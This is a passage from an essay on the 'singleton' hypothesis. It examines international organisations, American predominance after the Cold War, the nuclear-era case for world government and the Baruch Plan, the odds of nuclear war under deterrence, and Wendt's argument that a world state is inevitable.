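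An organisation can survive the departure of a powerful member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die as the share of members that leave rises, but that they tend to survive the exit of a regional hegemon, which often returns after reforms. UNESCO fits this pattern, as the United States has already left and rejoined it twice. The WHO has survived by cutting its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and raising other members' dues, but it could not make the United States pay the roughly $260 million it still owed.

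The UN has the same problem on a larger scale. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget at the end of 2025, with the United States owing most of it, and in January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of imminent financial collapse. The regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, less than a fiftieth of the annual spending that Costa proposed for the EU. A country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member would keep its veto in the Security Council.

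Governments have continued to create international institutions. A treaty on the high seas entered into force in January 2026. It provides for a conference of members and a procedure for creating protected areas in international waters. In 2025, China led the founding of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, but the organization can mediate only between parties that agree to take part. Trump launched a Board of Peace in January 2026 with himself as chairman. Its charter offers longer membership to countries that contribute $1 billion, but gives the board no authority over countries that do not join.

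### Bostrom's two powers

The present system lacks both powers in Bostrom's definition, though it has fragments of the second, which is effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory. The UN charges its members dues but cannot force them to pay. The International Seabed Authority comes closer to allocating territory, because it issues mining rights for the ocean floor beyond national waters, about half of the world's seabed. But the United States never joined it, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for the same seabed.

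International organisations entirely lack the power to prevent threats to their own existence and supremacy. Members can leave, stop paying or block the appointment of judges, and the organisations have to adapt. In *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010) call the UN and the international financial institutions a "proto-state" because their members, unlike the provinces of a federation, can go to war with one another and remain members. Russia has kept its seat and its veto since invading Ukraine, although the Charter bans such attacks. Chase-Dunn and Inoue hoped that significant democratic integration of the world might come within three decades. More than half of that time has passed, and the UN still cannot make its members pay their dues.

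## American predominance after the Cold War

International organisations mostly cannot enforce their own decisions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States seemed strong enough to enforce its decisions almost anywhere. It had the most powerful armed forces, the largest economy, most of the world's rich countries as allies and no serious rival. If a leading state can grow into a singleton, the United States had a good opportunity to do so.

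### The unipolar moment

In *The Unipolar Moment*, the columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990) called the world unipolar because only the United States had enough armed force, wealth and diplomatic influence to be "a decisive player in any conflict" it chose to join. Many commentators at the time instead expected Japan and Germany to become great powers alongside it. Krauthammer's main evidence was the response to Iraq's recent invasion of Kuwait. The UN had approved the response, but he thought that no other country would have acted without American pressure. He expected the United States to have equals in perhaps another generation, or within a decade if it ruined its own economy.

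The declassified documents in *Choosing Primacy* (2018) show George H. W. Bush's administration developing a strategy to keep the United States' lead. They cast doubt on the journalist Fareed Zakaria's claim that American policymakers assumed unipolarity would soon fade and welcomed the prospect. A draft defence plan that leaked in 1992 called for preventing any new rival from emerging.

William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity could last and would be peaceful. No state would start a war or a long rivalry with the United States, because none could hope to win. The United States could also calm regional disputes, and weaker powers would do better by siding with it than by opposing it. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, replied that the United States had been at war for 13 of the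 22 years since the Cold War ended. He agreed that a world with only one great power would have no wars between great powers, but he thought that power would often fight weaker states that resisted it.

### The size of the lead

According to Brooks and Wohlforth's *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), the United States was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and this would take only 3.5 per cent of its output. It spent three times as much on military research as the next six powers combined. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, the second largest, and its total research spending nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries combined.

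Earlier leading powers were strong either on land or in trade and at sea. Victorian Britain had the best navy, but France and Russia each had more soldiers and spent more on their forces. The American share of world output was less unusual. Krauthammer put it at 22 to 26 per cent for most of the twentieth century, so the American lead came as much from the Soviet collapse as from American growth.

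Alliances added greatly to American military power. In 2025 the 32 members of NATO accounted for 55 per cent of the world's military spending, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026). But allies could decline to help. France and Germany stayed out of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil.

### Short of a singleton

Monteiro distinguishes a unipolar power from a hegemon, which controls how every other state behaves abroad. A singleton would also need effective control over major matters inside those states. Brooks and Wohlforth report that Samuel Huntington wanted a stricter test for unipolarity, under which the leading state must be able to settle important international issues alone and no combination of other states must be able to stop it. The United States failed this test, but Brooks and Wohlforth object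 that nobody would have thought of applying it to any earlier power. Their objection is a fair defence of the word "unipolar", but a singleton would still have to pass Huntington's test.

Nuclear weapons were the clearest limit on American power. Krauthammer wanted the United States to disarm hostile states that acquired them, by force if necessary, and he named North Korea as a likely case. In 1994 Bill Clinton's administration considered bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, but negotiated instead because it feared a war that would devastate Seoul. The resulting agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. India and Pakistan had both tested weapons in 1998 despite American pressure. The United States did help persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the Soviet warheads on their soil, and Libya to abandon its programme. But those governments agreed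 to disarm, and the United States had no acceptable way to force a determined government to do so.

Russia was an even greater obstacle. Its economy shrank drastically in the 1990s, but it kept thousands of nuclear warheads. Monteiro notes an argument from 2006 that the United States had a chance of destroying them in a surprise attack. Only a very reckless government would have relied on that chance. The American position was weaker in this respect than it had been between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

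American control over other countries' borders and taxes was inconsistent. The United States led the coalition that reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1991, and NATO bombing forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo in 1999, but the United States could not make Russia return Crimea after 2014. In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it, while Britain and France kept similar taxes. The United States set tax rates directly in Iraq, where its administrators capped income tax at 15 per cent, but only after invading and occupying the country.

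Other countries could also go ahead without American approval. The United States withdrew from a planned Pacific trade agreement in 2017. Japan then led the remaining members to a new agreement, as the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan points out in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023).

### How much of the lead remains

The American lead has narrowed mainly because of China. SIPRI estimates that the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China on its military in 2025, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. Between 2016 and 2025, spending rose by 11 per cent in the United States and 62 per cent in China after inflation, which implies a ratio of about four to one in 2016.

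SIPRI also gives military spending as a share of national output, from which we can work out the size of each economy:

United States: $954 billion / 0.031 = about $31 trillion

China: $336 billion / 0.017 = about $20 trillion

China's economy was therefore about 64 per cent as large as America's at market exchange rates. Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back* gives 71 per cent for 2020, so China has recently lost ground by this measure. If we allow for lower prices in China, its economy has been larger than America's for about a decade.

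By the same method, the United States still produces a little over a quarter of world output, at the top of Krauthammer's range. It has not declined relative to the world as a whole. China has grown while others have fallen behind, above all Japan, whose economy went from half the size of America's in 2002 to about a seventh in 2025. The second-largest economy is thus only moderately closer in size to the American one than in 2002. The more important change is that it now belongs to China, a rival, rather than to Japan, an ally that depended on American protection.

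Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) think most people exaggerate the decline. *The Myth of Multipolarity* describes the present system as "partial unipolarity", in which the United States has less scope to act alone but still has no equal. The table combines the SIPRI figures with theirs.

| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy at market exchange rates, 2025 | $31 trillion | $20 trillion | 64% |
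| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion | 35% |
| Nuclear-powered submarines, 2023 | 68 | 12 | 18% |
| Share of profits in high-tech industries, 2023 | 53% | 6% | 11% |
| Income from patents and other intellectual property, 2021 | $125 billion | $12 billion | 10% |

Brooks and Wohlforth prefer the measures in the lower rows, because annual military spending covers only what a country spends in one year, while its forces take decades to build. They count 13 kinds of equipment needed to control the open sea, the air and space, and find that China has more than a third of the American level in only two, large surface warships and military satellites. They also distrust output as a measure. Research based on night-time lights suggests that China's economy has grown about a third more slowly than official figures show. In an earlier article, Brooks and Wohlforth noted that each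 iPhone sold in the United States added at least $229 to the recorded trade deficit with China, although Chinese workers earned $10 or less of that.

Lind (2024) replies that a challenger does not need to be an equal. She examined the great powers of 1820 to 1990 and found that many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's output. The Soviet Union kept up the Cold War for decades, though its output peaked at about 44 per cent of America's. China is well above that share, and Lind concludes that the world now has two superpowers. Joshua Shifrinson adds that Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914 and still mattered enormously. In his view, a country needs only a sufficient amount of "good enough" equipment.

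Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Brooks and Wohlforth ask whether China could replace the United States as a global military power, while Lind asks whether it could fight a serious war or sustain a long rivalry. Lind's question matters more for the singleton hypothesis, because a singleton must be able to prevent serious challenges as well as outrank the challengers. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that China has created a "fiercely contested zone" near its shores. Market exchange rates also understate China's military effort, since soldiers and shipyard workers cost less there.

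### Why the lead narrowed

The classic explanation is balancing, in which states arm or form alliances against whichever power threatens to dominate them. Kenneth Waltz argued in 2000 that even nuclear weapons had left international politics "a self-help arena". With no higher authority to protect them, states should fear any much stronger power, whatever its intentions, and act to restore a balance. In 2006, Christopher Layne also argued that American predominance could not last.

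Other states feared, or at least resented, American power but did little to balance it. Brooks and Wohlforth's 2002 article explains this by geography. The United States is across an ocean from the other major powers, which are close to one another. If China or Russia armed heavily against it, their neighbours would feel threatened first and would arm against them. Most major powers cut military spending as a share of output after 1995, and France, Germany and Russia opposed the Iraq war without forming an alliance. China's military budget has grown rapidly, but mostly because its economy has. In 2025 the budget was 1.7 per cent of output, the same as the average for the previous nine years, whereas the Soviet share stayed above 10 per cent throughout the Cold War.

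The spread of technology and growth explains much more. Poorer countries can copy what richer ones invented, so a well-organised poor country can grow faster than a rich one. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so it can match American output with a quarter of the income per person. China's share of world output rose from 4.5 per cent in 2000 to 11.3 per cent in 2014. It is less clear that China can turn this wealth into military power. Germany quickly built a fleet to rival Britain's before the First World War, but Brooks and Wohlforth think modern weapons are too complex to copy at that speed. Even so, China's income from intellectual property rose from under $1 billion in 2014 to almost $12 billion in 2021, so this obstacle seems to be shrinking.

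American defence spending fell from 5.4 per cent of output in 1990, when Krauthammer already thought it affordable, to 3.1 per cent in 2025. This decline is weak evidence for the view of some historians who blame overstretch, meaning that commitments abroad drain the economy. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did more damage to American confidence. In both countries, American forces overthrew the government within weeks and then spent years failing to establish a secure replacement. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, twenty years after losing it.

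Those failures strengthened an explanation based on domestic politics, which Krauthammer had anticipated. He was sure that the United States could afford its position but doubted that Americans would go on supporting it. Voters pay for the armed forces, but other countries share many of the benefits, such as safe shipping, and the expense is harder to justify without an enemy like the Soviet Union. The Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* argues that public debt and doubts about foreign commitments have left the country with more obligations than it can meet. In 2025 American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent, mainly because the government approved no new money to arm Ukraine. *An America adrift risks falling behind China* (Czin, 2026) warns that future presidents will not be able to rely on the alliances and military advantages their predecessors had. Domestic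 politics can explain why the United States used its power less, but it can't explain why China's economy grew.

American trade policy may have contributed to that growth. Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. Clinton hoped that trade would make the country more open. Critics have to show that China needed American markets and technology, that the United States could have withheld them, and that China would otherwise have stayed too poor to be a rival. China certainly benefited from the trade, but its economy had already been growing at nearly 10 per cent a year for two decades. Europe and Japan could also have gone on trading with it. The United States needed Dutch and Japanese help when it restricted sales of advanced chip-making machines to China from 2022. Containment in the 1990s would probably have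 delayed China's rise, but it is much less clear that containment could have prevented it.

### Means, will and cost

The United States lacked the means to become a singleton because other states had nuclear weapons. Even if it had wanted to rule Russia or China, it could not have disarmed them without risking its own destruction.

The United States could have conquered most other countries one at a time, but it had far too few troops to rule them all. In 2007 it had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, or roughly six for every thousand Iraqis, and still controlled the country only in part. The same ratio for the 6.4 billion people then living in other countries would have required about 39 million soldiers, and the United States had 1.4 million on active duty. This calculation overstates the number of American soldiers needed, because many countries might have submitted without an occupation, and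 an empire can recruit local troops, as Britain did in India. But local troops and officials might have served themselves or rebelled, the same problem that Persian kings faced with their governors.

Lack of will is harder to separate from cost as an explanation, because people rarely want what they cannot afford. No American government tried to tax or administer the world. The 1992 draft plan aimed to prevent rivals from emerging, which is close to the first of Bostrom's two powers, but later governments would not give up trade with China to achieve this.

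The American case is therefore good evidence that a large lead in wealth and conventional weapons is not enough to create a singleton. It is weaker evidence about a state that could disarm its rivals safely and supervise its subjects easily, because the United States could do neither. Even such a state might see little point in ruling everyone. American companies could already sell and invest in most of the world while other governments paid for their own police and schools. Open trade thus left the United States with less to gain from empire, and it also reduced the need for small states to be larger.

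## Nuclear weapons and the case for world government

In the 1990s, other countries' nuclear weapons kept the United States from disarming its rivals. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had them, so it was probably closer then to being able to impose a single world authority. In the same years many scientists, writers and politicians argued that the world needed such an authority, whoever led it, because the alternative was nuclear war.

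### The argument of 1945

"As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, wars are inevitable," wrote Einstein, in *Control of Atomic Bomb*, an article from the autumn of 1945. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote it, but Einstein repeated its main points for years. He thought the bomb had only made an old problem more urgent. He and others argued roughly as follows:

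1. No state can protect its people from atomic attack.
2. Rival states with their own armed forces will sooner or later fight a major war.
3. They would use atomic bombs in that war, with intolerable results.
4. Only a single authority in control of all major military force can prevent it.

If all four claims are true, states should hand their forces over to a world government.

Scientists provided much of the support for the first claim. Einstein and several colleagues founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946, as Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* recounts. The committee warned the public that there was no defence against the bomb and that other countries would learn to make it. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945), in *The Atomic Issue*, also pointed out that nobody could keep the secret, since most of the science was already well known.

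In an article of 18 August 1945, republished by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the coming war to destroy all the large cities, laboratories and centres of government on both sides, leaving small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. Einstein guessed that two thirds of humanity might die but that civilisation could recover. "Either war or civilization must end", Russell wrote. To end war, an international authority would have to control all the world's uranium, be the only body allowed to make atomic bombs, and have enough troops to guard both. Russell thought such an authority would be irresistible.

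Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government and give it all their military strength. The Soviets would write the first draft of its constitution, to ease their distrust. The government could intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority, as he believed was happening in Spain and Argentina. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but did not think this threatened peace. The Soviet Union would hardly have joined without this exception, but it meant that the rule would have applied only to weaker countries.

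Einstein feared that a world government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. He also thought that if states did not create one by agreement, the winner of a future war would impose one. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reproduces a 1947 passage in which he called world government "certain to come in time" and said the question was how much people would have to sacrifice for it. Under his proposal, members would not be free to leave, and he accepted that this could lead to civil war.

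Critics have concentrated on the same two dangers, civil war and tyranny. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) quotes Waltz, who wrote that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called world government "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". Waltz argued that the more a central government can do, the more reason people have to fight for control of it.

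The fourth claim is the most doubtful. Even if the first three are true, something less than a single authority might be enough to prevent the war.

### The world federalists

In October 1945 Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Koenig-Archibugi lists Winston Churchill, Jawaharlal Nehru and Léopold Sédar Senghor among those who endorsed world government between the 1930s and the 1950s. The Pan-African Congress of 1945, whose delegates included Kwame Nkrumah and Jomo Kenyatta, demanded independence for Black Africa "subject to inevitable world unity and federation", though most of Africa became independent without such a federation.

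In a Gallup poll in 1946, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled the armed forces of all nations, including their own, and 24 per cent were against. The main American group campaigning for world government, the United World Federalists, formed in 1947 and had nearly 50,000 members two years later. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and about twenty senators sponsored resolutions to make a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy, but neither chamber adopted one. Support was also less firm than the poll suggests, because saying yes did not commit anyone to accept Soviet inspectors or be outvoted by foreigners.

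The movement collapsed soon afterwards. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, traces its end to the failure of talks on controlling the bomb in late 1946. That date better describes when governments lost interest than when the public did, since the movement was still gaining members and congressional sponsors in 1949. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, and the American campaign against suspected communists then made it hard to advocate a government shared with the Soviet Union. Many of the more than twenty state legislatures that had passed resolutions in favour of world federation withdrew them. Craig puts the worldwide membership of the World Federalist Movement, the international organisation that still exists, at 30,000 to 50,000, no more than the American group alone had in 1949.

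Niebuhr had meanwhile become one of the movement's best-known critics. In 1949 he argued that a constitution cannot create the trust and common loyalty that a government needs. Craig reports that by about 1960 Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to create one.

### The Baruch Plan

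Governments did negotiate over a much narrower form of world authority. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, proposed one to the US State Department. They thought inspection alone would fail, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any national plant of this kind would be illegal, which meant inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system broke down.

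The financier Bernard Baruch turned this into the official American proposal and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His main addition was punishment for violations. Baruch (1946) said in *The Baruch Plan*, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
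|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls, including a survey of uranium | Ban atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | US gives them up once controls work | US destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | International authority runs them | States keep them |
| Violators | Punishment without a veto | Punishment under national law; veto remains |

The two plans were incompatible because each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could have gone on building its own in secret. If the Soviet Union had first revealed its mines and factories, the United States could have withdrawn from the agreement and kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this second possibility a "hidden U.S. veto".

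The public argument was mostly about the Security Council veto, which mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. Baruch's authority would not have been a singleton. Unlike Russell's, it would have had no bombs or army and would have depended on its strongest members to enforce its rules.

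In December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and was never adopted. Neither side had much hope for the negotiations. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's files to show that he followed the talks closely and approved permanent international inspection bodies, though only within the Security Council system. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Harry Truman refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviets could not make their own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plan's details are therefore hard to blame for its failure, since the two governments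 agreed that the danger was enormous but still did not trust each other.

### Four years of monopoly

Russell had foreseen that neither country would agree to pool its weapons. In the same article he described another way to reach a single authority, "less desirable" but still better than the end of civilisation. The United States could use its temporary lead to demand that every country disarm or enter a close military alliance with it. He thought that if this took one or two wars, they would be short. He doubted that Washington would do it, because it had too much respect for international justice. Two weeks later he wrote in a letter that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. Craig attributes to him a plainer argument for war against the Soviet Union.

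If the policy had worked, the United States could have stopped any other country from building a bomb, which would have given it the first of Bostrom's two powers. But having the only nuclear weapons was not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. In May 1949 a secret American military study, the Harmon report, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost about 27 million people. The report concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

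American ground forces could not have made up the difference. They had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and they would have had to search the largest country in the world for hidden laboratories. Stalin does not seem to have felt very constrained by the American nuclear monopoly, since he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it ended.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. By the time the United States had enough bombs to do decisive damage, it was about to lose its monopoly. A few officials still wanted to attack. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned his remarks. NSC 68, a government strategy paper from that spring, had already rejected a preventive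 attack, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably would not work. The United States did show restraint, but we can't tell how much it would have shown if it had had a plan that promised a quick victory.

### Success or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The usual explanation is deterrence, which relies on the same lack of defence that the scientists cited as a reason for world government. If each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, for example from hidden submarines, neither gains by striking first. Nuclear powers have fought one another, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, but they have kept the fighting limited. This record counts against the claim that only a single authority can prevent a catastrophic war.

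Deterrence explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this largely to a taboo, a belief that such weapons are too abhorrent to use. The taboo may be weaker among the public than among officials. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, almost 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

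Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. SIPRI (2026) counts nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every other country has renounced the bomb and accepts inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty requires much less of its members than Baruch proposed, and North Korea was able to leave.

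The record also includes close calls. As American ships were forcing a Soviet submarine to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, opposed it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One can read these cases as evidence that people draw back from nuclear war when they have to, or that the world survived because the right people happened to be on duty.

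A rough calculation helps show how much we can learn from 77 years of mutual deterrence (1949 to 2026). If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of avoiding it for all 77 is (1 − p)^77.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none from 1949 to 2026 | Chance of none in the next 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 82% |
| 1% | 46% | 13% |
| 2% | 21% | 2% |
| 5% | 2% | Under 0.01% |

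The record makes a yearly risk of 5 per cent very unlikely, but it does little to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The table also assumes a constant risk, when the risk was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995. If a nuclear war would have left few people alive, the record is even weaker evidence, because people alive today would tend to look back on a history without nuclear war whatever the risk had been.

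The argument of 1945 was wrong about how little time was left, but it may yet be right about the long run. Craig quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who wrote that the trouble with deterrence is that "it can't last out the necessary timespan". However, a world government would carry its own yearly risk. Its provinces would still know how to make bombs, as Niebuhr's point about the secret implies, and could use them in a civil war. If the chance of a nuclear civil war were also 1 per cent a year, replacing deterrence with a world government would not reduce the risk.

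### Deudney's case for union

Scholars returned to the subject after the Cold War. Craig attributes this renewed interest to the end of the rivalry that had made world government impossible, and to problems such as climate change and terrorism, which every state wants solved at others' expense. He expected interest to fade if a power such as China rose quickly and a new cold war began, and much of that has since happened.

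Craig considers *Bounding Power* (2006), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, the fullest modern case for a world government. Deudney argues that people are secure only if they share a government with everyone who can easily destroy them. When weapons could devastate a valley, the valley needed one government. Missiles can now devastate any country within an hour, so by his argument the whole planet needs one. Unlike Wendt, Deudney does not think this makes world government inevitable, since states may tolerate anarchy until it ends in a nuclear war. History since 1945 supports his caution, because the number of states has more than doubled even as weapons have come to threaten the whole planet.

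Deudney also has an answer to the fear of tyranny. He argues that governments justify conscription, heavy taxes and censorship by pointing to foreign enemies, and a world government would have none. Turchin and Gavrilets, however, expect a world state to fall apart because it has no foreign enemies. Deudney's answer is incomplete, because a world government would still have to look for people secretly building bombs, and that search could justify a great deal of surveillance.

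Partly for this reason, he prefers what he calls "negarchy" to a central ruler with a monopoly of force. In a negarchy, the members bind one another through checks that none can remove alone. His model is the early American union, whose states kept their own militias. For nuclear weapons, this would mean deep cuts that each side can verify, and storing the remaining warheads away from their missiles so that no leader could launch them quickly. If members could still withdraw, such an arrangement would not be a singleton, but it could remove much of the danger that led Einstein to want one.

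Arms control has helped shrink nuclear arsenals without a world government. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has 12,187 now, according to SIPRI, a fall of more than four fifths. Treaties with inspections account for some of the decline, and the collapse of the Soviet Union and voluntary cuts by both superpowers account for much of the rest.

These restraints are now weakening. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that this left the two countries without a treaty limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. According to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits, but Donald Trump declined, and his administration called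 for a new agreement that would include China. In May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty deadlocked over Iran, as earlier ones had over other regional disputes in 2015 and 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that such conferences should not focus on regional issues. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of warheads available for use has begun to rise, increasing by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

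On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, and that Xi, in remarks released before the meeting, left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Baruch and Gromyko had disagreed eighty years earlier over the order in which rivals should disarm. Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, and called this "a hard thing" for him to do. As of December, no negotiations on limits had begun.

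## Arguments that a world state is inevitable

Deudney thinks that nuclear weapons make a world government necessary, but not that anyone is bound to create one. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that a world state will come even if nobody sets out to create one. If Wendt is right, a world state would still come even if the historical trend towards fewer polities stalled for centuries. Craig, in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, calls Wendt perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations.

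### Explaining a process by its end

Forecasts like Taagepera's extrapolate from a decline that has lasted five thousand years, assuming that whatever caused it will keep operating. A teleological explanation instead accounts for a process by the end state it leads to. Wendt models his explanation on the growth of an animal. A puppy does not try to become a dog, but it will become one unless it dies first, and a biologist who did not know what an adult dog was like could not fully explain how puppies grow.

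Wendt denies that the future causes the past, though his argument may sound that way. A marble dropped anywhere into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because of the bowl's shape, which is there from the start. Theorists of self-organising systems call such a resting place an attractor. We can predict where the marble will stop without knowing its path, and Wendt likewise claims to know where world politics will end up but not how it will get there.

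The comparison works only if every arrangement short of a world state is unstable and a world state is stable. Wendt cares much less about dates. In a January 2003 draft, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. In the article published that December, he changed the guess to "100–200(?) years" and added that nothing in the theory depended on it.

### Kant and Hegel

Kant and Hegel also thought that conflict gives history a direction, but neither expected it to end in a world state. In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Purpose* (1784), Kant wrote that people have an "unsocial sociability", meaning that they need company but each wants their own way. Their quarrels eventually drive them to live under laws, and he expected the cost of wars and armaments to push states in the same direction. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that states should become republics,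 because citizens who have to fight and pay for wars will hesitate to start them. The republics would then form a federation with no power to coerce its members.

As Wendt points out, Kant's 1784 essay seems to favour a federation that can enforce its laws, and by 1795 Kant was describing a voluntary one as second best. But he thought states would refuse to give up their sovereignty. He also thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

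Hegel's account in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) begins with two people who each want the other to acknowledge them as free. They fight, and the one who is more afraid of dying becomes the other's slave. The master is left unsatisfied, because the acknowledgement now comes from someone whose opinion he does not respect. Only people who recognise each other as equals can both get what they want, and they need a state whose laws protect that equality. Hegel thought that states also want recognition from one another. But he saw no judge above them, so he expected them to keep going to war over disputes they could not resolve by agreement.

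Wendt thinks the struggle between states will end in a common state, as Hegel's struggle between individuals does. He argues that Kant and Hegel could not have foreseen how destructive war would become.

### Weapons and recognition

Deudney treats new weapons as coming from outside the international system, whereas Wendt argues that anarchy itself produces them. States with no authority above them can't be sure of one another's intentions, so each has a reason to seek better weapons than its rivals, and the rivals have to copy those weapons or risk defeat. War therefore tends to become more destructive for as long as anarchy lasts.

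He does not think this is enough to produce a world state. As the philosopher Gregory Kavka noted, a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is safer than a lone person in Hobbes's state of nature, so states may prefer a stand-off to a common government. Hobbes's argument also explains why people should obey a government that already exists, but not how they could form one when nobody can trust the others to keep a promise to disarm. Baruch and Gromyko faced this problem in 1946. Even if a government did form, its soldiers would have the same reasons to distrust one another.

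Wendt argues that people want recognition as well as safety. Recognition means, at a minimum, being a legal person with rights, whom others may not kill or exploit as they please. People also want respect for what makes them special, such as being a great power or God's chosen people. A world state would only have to keep the competition for this respect peaceful, not satisfy every demand for it. As evidence that people want recognition about as much as safety, Wendt cites the willingness of many to die for it in wars and revolutions.

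Wendt also thinks mutual recognition changes the people and states that grant it. When European states accepted one another's sovereignty in 1648, he argues, each gained rights that it held only as a member of a group, and they became willing to defend the group's rules against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. (Many historians think the treaties of 1648 did much less.) In his view, a shared identity could then create trust that self-interest cannot. In a later interview with Science 2.0, he called recognition the most important cause and technology a secondary one.

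### The five stages

| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt thinks it will not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; they treat one another as enemies | Rivals exhaust themselves, or one conquers the other |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited war is still allowed | War gets costlier, and people resist dying when their state's survival is not at stake |
| World society | The rights of foreign individuals too, and peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim if a state turns aggressive |
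| Collective security | A duty to defend every member | Members can still leave, rearm or withdraw their recognition |
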